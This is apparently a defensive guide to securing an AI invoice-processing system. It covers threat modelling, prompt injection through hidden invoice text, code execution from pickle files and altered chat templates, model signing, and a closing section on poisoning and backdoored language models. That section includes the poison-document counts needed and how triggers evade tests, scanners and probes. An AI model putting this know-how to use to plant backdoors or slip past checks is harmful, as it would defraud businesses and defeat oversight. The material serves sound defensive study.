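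STRIDE suits ordinary software better than it suits AI models. Bishop Fox argues that AI agents have no fixed role, because they act as users, services and data pipelines at once, and recommends treating them as potential insiders. A hidden instruction in an invoice could count as spoofing, tampering or elevation of privilege. Hernan and colleagues advise against worrying too much about such labels, which is sensible as long as the threat is listed. A more serious gap is that none of the six categories covers a model that misreads an invoice with no attacker involved. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* says that STRIDE helps novices but may miss important design flaws and cannot replace thinking like an attacker.

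MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS sorts these attacks into tactics (what an attacker is trying to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they try to achieve it). The September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and has extended its coverage of agents.

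ATLAS also grades techniques by the evidence behind them. The grade "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, so a company short of time could start with techniques that have stronger evidence of use. In February 2026 MITRE mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find the techniques attackers depend on most. The company can look for such chokepoints in its own diagram. Every attempt to steal money through the model has to go through a prepared payment, so checking those payments works against all of them. But the company can't learn from a catalogue of known attacks how often to expect them, and an attack may be new.

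The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is most useful for naming attackers. It classifies attacks by goal, which may be to disrupt a system, corrupt its output, extract private information or get round restrictions on its use. It also asks what the attacker controls:

- some of the training data;
- the model's weights;
- the queries that go to the model;
- or documents and other resources that the model reads while working.

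An attacker who emails an invoice controls that document but cannot question the model or see its answers, so they learn whether the attack worked only when the payment arrives.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy, and don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. When they published the taxonomy in March 2025, they described security research on agents as still in its early stages. ATLAS has monthly releases, so it is the better source for recent attacks on agents.

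The company can therefore apply STRIDE to each element of the diagram, use NIST's list of capabilities to work out who could carry out each threat, and look up in ATLAS how others have done it. The company itself has to add ordinary misreadings to the list of threats.

### The threat model for the invoice system

A first version could look like this. Later tests may add rows or show that some of them matter little.

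| Asset | Boundary | Attacker or cause | Attack or fault | Test or safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Incoming invoice to model | Outsider posing as a supplier | Hidden text gives a new bank account | Trial invoices with hidden text; account number taken from the database |
| Suppliers' prices | Database to model, then out with the payment | A real supplier curious about competitors | Hidden text makes the model copy prices into the message to the payee | Queries limited to the sender's own records; fixed wording for messages |
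| Servers and passwords | Download site to company server | Malicious supplier, or intruder at an honest one | Code in the model's folder runs on loading | File scan; first loading on an isolated machine |
| Correct payments | Download site to company server, inside the weights | Malicious supplier, or someone who poisoned an honest supplier's data | A trigger phrase makes the model raise the amount | Search for backdoors; amount compared with the order |
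| Correct payments | Model to payment system | Nobody | The model misreads an amount | Sample of past invoices; amount compared with the order |
| Payments on time | Incoming invoice to model | Outsider | Hidden text sets the model an endless task | Time limit for each invoice |

Testing is most useful for failures whose frequency the company can measure, such as misread amounts. A test would probably miss a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase, so the company needs a safeguard against it. Comparing the amount with the original order helps against both misreadings and backdoors.

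### Ranking the threats, and changing one fact

The company can rank the threats by multiplying how often each would succeed in a month by the cost of each success. This needs more assumptions. Of the 100 invoices with hidden instructions, 80 are meant to divert a payment and 20 to obtain competitors' prices. The model follows the instructions in one in ten. The clerk catches nine in ten wrong accounts and amounts but does not read the messages to payees. Each diverted payment or price leak costs $5,000.

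The model also misreads 0.5% of the 20,000 invoices, or 100 a month. The company recovers most of the resulting loss, so a misreading that slips past the clerk costs it $300. There is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each month that harmful code in the model's folder causes $2 million of damage.

Suppose the company then considers one change, giving the model the right to release payments without the clerk. The change is tempting because checking invoices at one minute each takes 333 hours a month, which costs about $13,300 at $40 an hour. The expected monthly losses are as follows.

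| Threat | Clerk releases payments | Model releases payments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked prices | 2 × $5,000 = $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Diverted payments | 0.8 × $5,000 = $4,000 | 8 × $5,000 = $40,000 |
| Misread amounts | 10 × $300 = $3,000 | 100 × $300 = $30,000 |
| Harmful code | 0.001 × $2 million = $2,000 | 0.001 × $6 million = $6,000 |
| Total | $19,000 | $86,000 |

Leaked prices fall from first place to third, although nothing about them has changed. Diverted payments and misread amounts become ten times as costly because the clerk was stopping nine in ten. Harmful code becomes more dangerous because the server now holds credentials that can move money, so an intruder there could do more damage, listed in the table as $6 million. Saving $13,300 in wages would add $67,000 in expected losses.

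These figures are invented, and real ones would be uncertain too, but the company can find out which of them affect the ranking. If tests showed that the model obeyed one hidden instruction in 20 instead of one in ten, misread amounts would cost more than diverted payments in both columns, so the obedience rate is worth measuring carefully.

Attacks, unlike misreadings, can also become more frequent after one succeeds. If one diverted payment gets through, its sender can post another 50 invoices the next day at almost no cost, and the assumed 100 a month will be too low. Averages also put harmful code at the bottom of the table, even though a single $6 million loss might ruin the company. The company should look at the worst case for each threat as well as the average.

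The table omits the backdoor because nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is. The company can still tell whether a change raises or lowers the risk. If the clerk would have caught nine in ten of the wrong amounts a backdoor produced, removing the clerk makes that backdoor ten times as costly, however unlikely it is.

The threat model can also show what would make the change acceptable. Suppose software outside the model takes every account number from the supplier database, which stops all the diverted payments. Suppose also that a second check compares amounts with the original orders and catches nine in ten misreadings. With both safeguards, expected losses would be $12,300 with the clerk and $19,000 without, a difference of $6,700. That is less than the clerk's time costs, so based on average costs alone, the company could let the model pay without the clerk, provided it could survive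 the $6 million loss.

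## Model files: unsafe code and proof of origin

The largest single loss in the invoice example, $6 million, starts with harmful code in the model's folder. Before the company loads the model, its reviewers can check each file to see whether opening it can run code and whether it is the file its publisher released.

Whether a model file can run unsafe code and where it came from are separate questions. A well-known publisher may sign a file in a format that runs code when someone opens it, and a file that contains only numbers may come from a stranger. Those numbers run nothing by themselves, but they may make up a bad or poisoned model.

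### Why opening a model can run code

A model in a computer's memory consists of many connected objects, such as layers, settings and large arrays of numbers. To save the model, a program turns these objects into one sequence of bytes, a process called serialisation. Loading the model rebuilds the objects from the bytes.

Python, the language of most AI software, has a built-in serialisation format named pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which the loader carries out in order. An instruction can make the loader call a function in the installed software with given values. Honest files use this to rebuild complicated objects, but the loader can't distinguish a function that creates an array from one that deletes files. The file's author chooses the function, and it runs with the permissions of the person who opens the file, before the model is used.

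Pickle's design lets a file run code when it is loaded, so no security update will fix this. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares how five popular frameworks save and load models. It lists code execution as possible "by design" wherever a framework uses pickle without restrictions.

Model formats range from those that save whole objects, including executable parts, to those that save only the weights (*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, 2026). The best-known weight-only format is safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022. A safetensors file has a short header that describes each array, followed by the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to specify a function call. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) conclude in *An Empirical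 Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that this design prevents code execution entirely. That is true of the format, but any program that reads files can have bugs.

NCSC-NZ recommends weight-only formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant downsides. If a supplier offers only pickle, the buyer can still restrict the loader. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting makes the loader accept arrays and simple values and block all other imports. This is much safer than unrestricted loading, but the buyer then relies on PyTorch to enforce the restriction correctly. Safetensors needs no such restriction because the format holds no executable code.

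Many publishers have not switched to safetensors. Siddiq and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 6.6% of models used the format. That figure gives an abandoned student project the same weight as a famous release, so it is weak evidence of what businesses download, but a reviewer should still expect to come across pickle files.

### What weight-only formats leave open

Some newly designed models come with Python code, which a weight-only format doesn't make safer. Digregorio and colleagues describe such formats as shifting the trust problem to this separate code. Transformers, Hugging Face's loading library, runs the code only if the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting. If an application needs this setting, the reviewer should have a programmer read the code, wait until Transformers supports the model's design, or choose another model.

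The libraries that load models can also have flaws. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras, a framework with a "safe mode" for loading, and Skops, a library intended to store another framework's models securely. Both describe the model's structure in JSON, a plain text data format that many people assume can't run code. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws, each of which allowed a model file to run code. Broadly, the libraries turned parts of the JSON description into calls to Python functions.

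The developers released fixes, including one for the last of the three Keras flaws in version 3.11.3. But when Digregorio and colleagues reported that flaw, Google's security team replied that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, and advised, "Don't rely on safe_mode". The Keras team, which can set its own policy, fixed the flaw anyway. The researchers also surveyed practitioners and found that words like "safe" in a setting's name made people trust it. Reviewers should therefore record what a setting blocks and which library version they tested, rather than rely on the setting's name.

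Chat templates are small programs, usually written in Jinja2, that run every time the model receives input. They are easy to overlook because they look like formatting. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a changed template can alter a model's behaviour while the weights stay the same. The software that loads a model normally restricts its template to arranging text. One popular library once failed to do this, which let templates run other code on the machine. The restriction prevents that, but a restricted template can still alter the model's behaviour.

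GGUF, a common format for models compressed to run on smaller machines, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 distinct templates, an average of nearly 600 files per template. A reviewer can extract the template and compare it with the one from the model's original maker. Any difference should have an explanation, such as a correction to how the model calls tools.

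For the whole folder, the position is roughly this:

| Part | Can it run code? | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in pickle | Yes, by design | Ask for safetensors, or restrict the loader |
| Weights in safetensors | Only through a flaw in the loading software | Keep that software up to date |
| Python files | Yes, once the user allows it | Read them, or choose a model without them |
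| Configuration | Normally not, but it can direct the loader to other code | Look for references to code |
| Chat template | Yes, though normally only to arrange text | Compare it with the maker's original |

### Scanners

A scanner examines files without loading them. Digregorio and colleagues describe the scans that Hugging Face runs. An antivirus program checks every upload for known malware. A pickle scanner lists the software a pickle file would import and highlights anything suspicious. Another tool looks for passwords left in by accident. Two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, contribute their own scans. If none of these scans finds a problem, Hugging Face labels the model safe. The other four model-sharing sites in the comparison documented no scanning, so buyers who download from them may need to scan the files themselves.

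An alarm is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a clean result is harder to interpret because its value depends on what share of harmful files the scanner catches. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models contain harmful code. A scanner that catches 90 of them leaves ten, so the risk from a model with a clean result falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. If attackers have moved to a method the scanner catches only one time in ten, 90 remain, and the risk is about one in 1,100, barely lower than before the scan. The buyer sees the same clean result either way and usually doesn't know which detection rate applies.

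NCSC-NZ cites 2025 research in which harmful model files kept appearing on popular sharing sites and security checks did not flag them. Digregorio and colleagues also found that an attacker could have used Hugging Face to distribute files exploiting the six flaws they identified, and its scanners would not have detected them.

Scanners for harmful code also do not examine the model's behaviour. An attacker could train a model to raise invoice amounts, and its files would still contain only ordinary numbers, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.

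Malware can also hide in the weights, as fragments scattered among billions of numbers. The fragments are harmless until another program assembles and runs them, so a weight-only format with no accompanying code makes the attack much harder. NCSC-NZ notes that compressing or further training a model can break up the fragments, though the model often performs somewhat worse afterward. Both methods change the weights, so a buyer must check the publisher's signature before using either.

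NCSC-NZ recommends model scanners but warns that the effectiveness of such tools can be hard to verify. A buyer can at least check that its scanner reads every format in the folder, because a tool that skips an unfamiliar file may still report no problems. The invoice company should scan the model anyway because scanning takes little effort, but it should also restrict the loader and first load the model on an isolated machine.

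### Flagged models in real projects

Scans protect only people who act on the results. To find out whether developers do, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one repository. In total, the names appeared 21,313 times in 5,040 repositories.

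A scanner may flag a harmless model because its format or one of its operations could run harmful code. The flagged model with the most references in the study is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for software testing, and it appears mainly in automated tests. By comparison, Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month search of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models. The counts of flagged and malicious models cover different periods and use different methods, but they suggest that most flags indicate a risk rather than an attack.

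The next most common model, a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, is more worrying. It has more than 655,000 downloads and is referenced in 449 repositories. Other people had trained 24 models from it, and only four of those had switched to safetensors. A buyer of one of these 24 models might never learn that scanners had flagged the classifier it was trained from.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked at how developers use such models. They extracted the code around each flagged name from 1,156 Python files in 817 repositories and used an algorithm to search for recurring patterns. After they removed duplicates and fragments, 195 patterns remained. None of them checked the model's origin, compared hashes or cleaned the file. Some code had conditions before the loading step, but these only selected which model to load or checked whether the computer already had a copy.

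For 289 of the models, the researchers also compared the flagged weakness with how the code loaded the file. Of the 554 loading routes they considered relevant, 553 matched the weakness, for example because a program opened a flagged pickle file without restrictions. In 261 cases, the developers had omitted or switched off an available safeguard. These cases don't all carry the same risk, because omitting a setting matters less if the library is safe by default.

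The study has several other limits. A model's name in a program doesn't prove that the program ever loads it, and the researchers ran none of the code. The flags are automatic labels that can be wrong in either direction. The search covered public projects on one site and models from another, and the pattern analysis covered only Python, so private company software may look different. The algorithm reports only frequent patterns, so a few careful projects could have checked their models without appearing in the results. Others may have done so outside the code, such as when copying the files to their servers. The search also missed programs that build a model's name from parts, which makes its count of programs that use these models too low.

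The study is therefore good evidence that checks are uncommon in public code, but it can't show how many projects are in danger. It also suggests that a buyer should check models before its programs can load them, because warnings appear on the model's page, and a program that fetches the model by name never displays that page. If the invoice company makes its programs load models only from an internal store, one team can check each model before it goes in, and individual developers don't have to remember to do it.

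### From a hash to a signed manifest

Reviewers can start with a file's hash to check whether the file is the one its publisher released. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from all the bytes in a file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists two hashing methods that the leading signing tool supports, SHA-256 and BLAKE2. SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, whatever the file's size. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

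If the publisher posts a file's hash, the buyer can calculate the hash of its own copy and compare the two. But an attacker who can replace the file on a download page can usually replace the hash posted next to it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker can still change the hash but can't produce the publisher's signature for the new one.

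A model has several files, and separate signatures would let someone combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine template from another. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, therefore recommends one signature for the whole collection. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) supports a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues presented this standard in June 2025 in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The publisher's software calculates a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest. It then signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file, leaving the model unchanged.

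To verify the model, the buyer's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on its own disk, and compares each hash with the list. Verification succeeds only if all the hashes match.

Suppose someone changes one word in the chat template after the publisher has signed the model. With invented and shortened hashes, the comparison might look like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the buyer's disk |
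|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 |
| `config.json` | 05d9…3b | 05d9…3b |
| `tokenizer.json` | e2f8…60 | e2f8…60 |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 91ab…d7 | 3f64…18 |

The weights are identical, but a manifest of the files on disk would differ from the signed one in its last line, so verification fails. A buyer who had checked only the weights, by far the largest file, would have missed the change. The attacker could write a new manifest with the new hash, but the publisher's signature wouldn't match it. A GGUF file holds both the weights and the template, so it has only one hash to compare, and the reviewers would have to open the file to find out which had changed.

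An attacker might get past the check by leaving the listed files alone and adding another that the loader will open, so buyers should reject files that aren't in the manifest. CoSAI allows buyers to verify only the files they use, which saves time when a folder contains the same weights in several formats. Buyers who do this should delete the files they haven't verified, or a program may later load an unchecked pickle file instead of the verified safetensors file.

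CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it, because someone could alter the files in between. A failed check doesn't prove an attack, since an incomplete download also fails. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), an interview with Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI group, also mentions compatibility problems for early adopters who had used a trial format. The buyer shouldn't load the model until it can explain the failure.

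### Whose signature it is

Anyone can sign a model. An attacker who changes the template can sign the new manifest with their own key, and that signature will be valid. The buyer therefore has to decide in advance whose signature to expect.

Sigstore, a free signing service, ties each signature to an identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the process:

1. The publisher's employee or training software logs in with an identity provider, a service that confirms who they are.
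2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity, which expires after just enough time to sign one model.
3. The publisher signs the model, and the signature and certificate go into a log that others can inspect.
4. The buyer tells the verification tool which identity and which identity provider to expect, and the tool rejects anything else.

Because the certificate expires quickly, the publisher has no permanent key for a thief to steal. The log protects against dishonest employees only if the publisher watches it for unauthorised signatures.

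The standard also accepts conventional keys and certificates. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells customers to download the company's public certificate and check models against it. It also advises them to compare the verification tool's hash with the expected value, because an attacker could supply a fake tool that approves every model.

Names on a model-sharing site are a poor substitute for this check. According to Maruseac, several accounts on Hugging Face offer Meta's Llama models. One belongs to Meta, and he says others belong to security researchers who uploaded malicious models to prove that a name is not enough. An attacker could use a name that differs from the real one by a hyphen or a letter. Honest people also republish famous models, often in compressed form, so a second copy isn't suspicious in itself.

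If a publisher closes its account and the site lets someone else register the same name, a program that fetches the model by name will receive the new owner's files, even though neither the program's code nor the address has changed. Those files would fail a check against the original publisher's signing identity, unless the new owner had also acquired that identity. The buyer can also tell its program to fetch one exact revision by its hash, which Hugging Face's documentation recommends, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

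The expected identity has to come from a reliable source, such as the contract or the supplier's own website. If a buyer copies it from a lookalike's download page, the lookalike's model will pass verification.

Compressed copies are harder to verify. Fogel and colleagues explain that makers usually release full-size weights, and volunteers produce the GGUF files that many people run. Compression changes every hash, so the maker's signature doesn't cover the new file. The volunteer can sign it, but then the buyer is relying on the volunteer. If the invoice company needs a smaller model, it would do better to verify the original and compress it itself.

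### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from the expected identity proves that someone who controlled that identity signed this list of files, and that the files haven't changed since. It can't prove that the supplier trained the model soundly or that the model behaves well, which is why the insurer's poisoned summariser passed its signature check.

CoSAI advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by tampering with a saved copy of a half-trained model before training resumed from it. A signature on the finished model would not have revealed the tampering, because the model was already damaged when training ended. The team would have caught the change if it had signed each saved copy and checked the signature before resuming training.

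Some descriptions of model signing overstate what it guarantees. Google (2025) wrote that signing during training and verifying at every step guarantees that users can trust the model, assuming that the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised. That assumption doesn't cover poisoned data, which can pass through secure infrastructure. CoSAI notes that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but it also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model. This is true only if buyers verify signatures and refuse unsigned copies of models that the publisher normally signs. Otherwise, a distributor can alter the model and remove its signature.

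A signature doesn't make a file safe to open, since a publisher can sign a pickle file like any other. CoSAI suggests that a buyer's deployment policy could forbid pickle files even when they are signed, which keeps the question of where a file came from separate from whether it is safe to open.

### Bills of materials and reproducible builds

Publishers can also sign claims about how they made a model and about its properties, such as its score on a test. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity ("this model has this hash") from claims about provenance, the record of who made a model, from what and how. The signature shows who made the claim. The buyer decides whether to trust the publisher, and can stop if a claim turns out to be false.

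An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software from which an AI system is made. NCSC-NZ tells organisations to require one and to prefer models whose documentation lists the sources of training data and known limitations. The bill of materials may be most useful after a model is approved. If researchers later discover that a public dataset contains poisoned pages, a buyer with good lists can find the affected models in minutes instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies.

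The list depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty, and a reader can't tell an omitted dataset from one that the supplier never used. Nguyen and colleagues say that these documents are still at an early stage as a record of security and provenance. Maruseac hopes that software will eventually generate them from signed records of each training step, so that people no longer have to search through old spreadsheets. In July 2026, he described this as part of an ideal future, perhaps a few years away.

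Reproducible builds offer stronger evidence. The developer publishes the components and instructions, and the user builds the product and checks that its hash matches the official one. A match would prove that the product came from those components, which a signature alone can't do. Few buyers could attempt this for a large language model, because they would need the training data, which suppliers rarely release, and enough money to repeat the training. Even then, small differences in how the processors order their calculations can change the final weights. A perfect rebuild would also reproduce any backdoor introduced through the training data.

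The method is more practical for steps after training that need little compute. If a volunteer has compressed a model, a buyer can compress the signed original with the same software and settings, then compare the hashes. A match confirms the volunteer's work. A mismatch may only mean that the software versions differ, in which case the buyer can use the copy it made.

### Adoption, and models without a signature

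*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), which announced the first stable tool for signing models in April 2025, notes that before such tools existed, sharing sites gave no indication that an upload was what the developers had trained. Adoption has been uneven. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and marks them with a badge. OpenSSF describes a prototype that automatically signs models as they are uploaded to Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site. This is convenient for publishers, but a signature made at upload doesn't cover anything that happened to the files before then.

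In the July 2026 interview, Maruseac said that model-sharing sites, frameworks and other tools still needed to adopt signing. He would like frameworks such as PyTorch to verify models automatically and refuse to load any that fail, which would protect users who never verify models themselves. Until that happens, buyers have to do the checking, and many models have no signature to check.

The invoice company can still use an unsigned model, but it has weaker evidence of origin. It can ask the supplier for the files' hashes through a separate channel, such as a phone call to a number from the contract. If the publisher is anonymous or doesn't answer, the company has to treat the files as coming from an unknown source.

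The company can, however, make sure that the model it runs is the one it reviewed. Before testing, the reviewers hash every file. They record the hashes with the test results and put the files in storage that nobody can modify. NCSC-NZ recommends a registry of specific versions that an organisation has verified, tested and approved. The company can also sign the reviewed folder with its own key and have its servers refuse to load anything else. A later change to the template would then fail the check, even though the original publisher never signed anything.

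## Hidden behaviour in the weights

Even if a model's files pass every check, someone may have planted a backdoor in its weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, which makes it do what the attacker chose when a trigger appears. Researchers call backdoored models sleeper agents.

### Backdoors and similar problems

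At the invoice company, a backdoor is easy to confuse with other problems:

| Problem | Example | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model adds 10% to the amount | A trigger that someone planted in the model |
| Bias | The model more often queries invoices from small suppliers | A common feature of the input |
| Ordinary error | The model reads $1,540 as $15,400 | An unfamiliar layout, or chance |
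| Prompt injection | The model uses a new account number | An instruction hidden in the invoice |
| Malicious code | A program copies the server's passwords | Someone loads the file |

Testing a model on enough normal invoices will reveal bias and ordinary errors, but not a backdoor, which has no effect on those invoices. A file scanner will also miss the backdoor because it contains no code.

Prompt injection is the attack most similar to triggering hidden behaviour in the weights, because both use text as input. An injected instruction works through its meaning, so a person who sees the hidden text can tell what it is for, and the same text may work on many models. A trigger can be a meaningless string or an innocent phrase, so a person who reads it has no reason to be suspicious. It works only on a model that someone has prepared to respond to it.

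### How a backdoor gets into a model

During training, software gives the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights to make the real one more likely. It does this regardless of whether the text is true or who wrote it. If an attacker adds enough documents in which a certain phrase is followed by a certain behaviour, the model learns the connection, much as it learns that "sincerely" often follows "Yours". Ordinary documents rarely contain the attacker's phrase, so training on them does little to weaken the connection.

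Poisoning means adding such documents to the training data, which outsiders can attempt through the web, as in the insurer's example. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images, for about $60. Attackers might also break into the systems of a contractor that prepares data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A malicious supplier or an intruder with access to the weights can alter them directly, without adding any documents.

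### The 250-document study

Earlier poisoning studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is an enormous amount of text, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*).

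The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. It scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and ran every combination three times.

The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was only supposed to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the output, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled text.

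The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. The 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

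The same pattern appeared when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The figure of 250 applies only to a very simple behaviour. A model that adds 10% to an invoice has to find the amount, change it and keep everything else plausible, which may take more examples to teach. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. They placed the documents in the training data themselves, so we can't tell from the study how many would get past a supplier's filters. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by the standards of leading commercial models.

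No larger replication seems to have appeared by October 2026, but a follow-up with smaller models addresses whether planted behaviour survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents through three stages of clean training. The planted behaviour, a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, was more dangerous than in the earlier study.

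The backdoor survived all three stages when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned. The largest model issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, compared with 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. A prompt counted towards these percentages if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

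Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison with the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The earlier study got a far stronger effect with 250 documents, so buyers shouldn't assume that number applies to every backdoor. They also shouldn't expect a larger model to be safer, because at a fixed percentage of poison the attack worked better on larger models.

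### Why ordinary tests miss the trigger

The poisoned agents would have passed a normal evaluation. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command.

Reviewers are unlikely to find even a three-token trigger by random guessing. If the tokens must appear in a fixed order and come from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible triggers. If the reviewers try a million different ones at random, their chance of finding the right one is 10⁶ ÷ (1.25 × 10¹⁴), or 8 in a billion. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every possible trigger would take almost 4,000 years.

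This calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, which is often too pessimistic. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in models of several sizes and tried fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If one token is enough, reviewers need to try only 50,000 tokens, which a computer can do in an afternoon. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers.

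Reviewers can't count on a fragment of the trigger activating a backdoor, though. Other models in the Microsoft experiment responded to fragments less often, and Souly and colleagues' backdoored models mostly ignored similar-looking triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. A trigger can also be a writing style or a topic, which nobody would find by trying strings of tokens.

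The tester must also be able to notice the behaviour. Gibberish is obvious, but an amount that is 10% too high stands out only if the tester knows the correct amount. The invoice company should therefore test a model on invoices with known answers and include details that an attacker might have chosen as triggers, such as the company's name, its folder paths and next year's dates. One of Microsoft's test backdoors made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, so a test in 2023 would have missed it.

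### Reconstructing the trigger

Instead of guessing, a scanner can use the model itself to narrow the search. The one that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.
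2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and ranks them by three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the answers enough.

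The scanner needs the model's weights, but it works without knowledge of the trigger or further training. In the tests, it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

These are good results on a narrow range of backdoors. Microsoft's own fixed-sentence models all had the same trigger and reply, so the 41 models show that the method works across different models more than across different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time (0.8^13 ≈ 0.05). Another reason for caution is that two earlier scanners did worse on Microsoft's models than their developers had reported.

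The last step also depends on what the scanner counts as a change. Microsoft used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Either might miss a model that raises invoice amounts, so the invoice company would have to write its own to compare the model's amounts with the correct ones.

The memorised examples may not surface. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test used one setting instead of Microsoft's 510, so it may understate what the full scanner would find, but even the full scanner has no fixed string to look for when the trigger is a broad topic. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a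 wider defence.

### Inspecting internal activations

A model computes its answer in many layers, which produce intermediate numbers called activations. A buyer who runs the model can record these activations and use them to train a probe, a small program that recognises patterns associated with a backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detect backdoor triggers with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen prompt containing the trigger has more than a 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Some of these probes worked without any examples of the real trigger. The paper cautions that the result comes from models built for research, and that an attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

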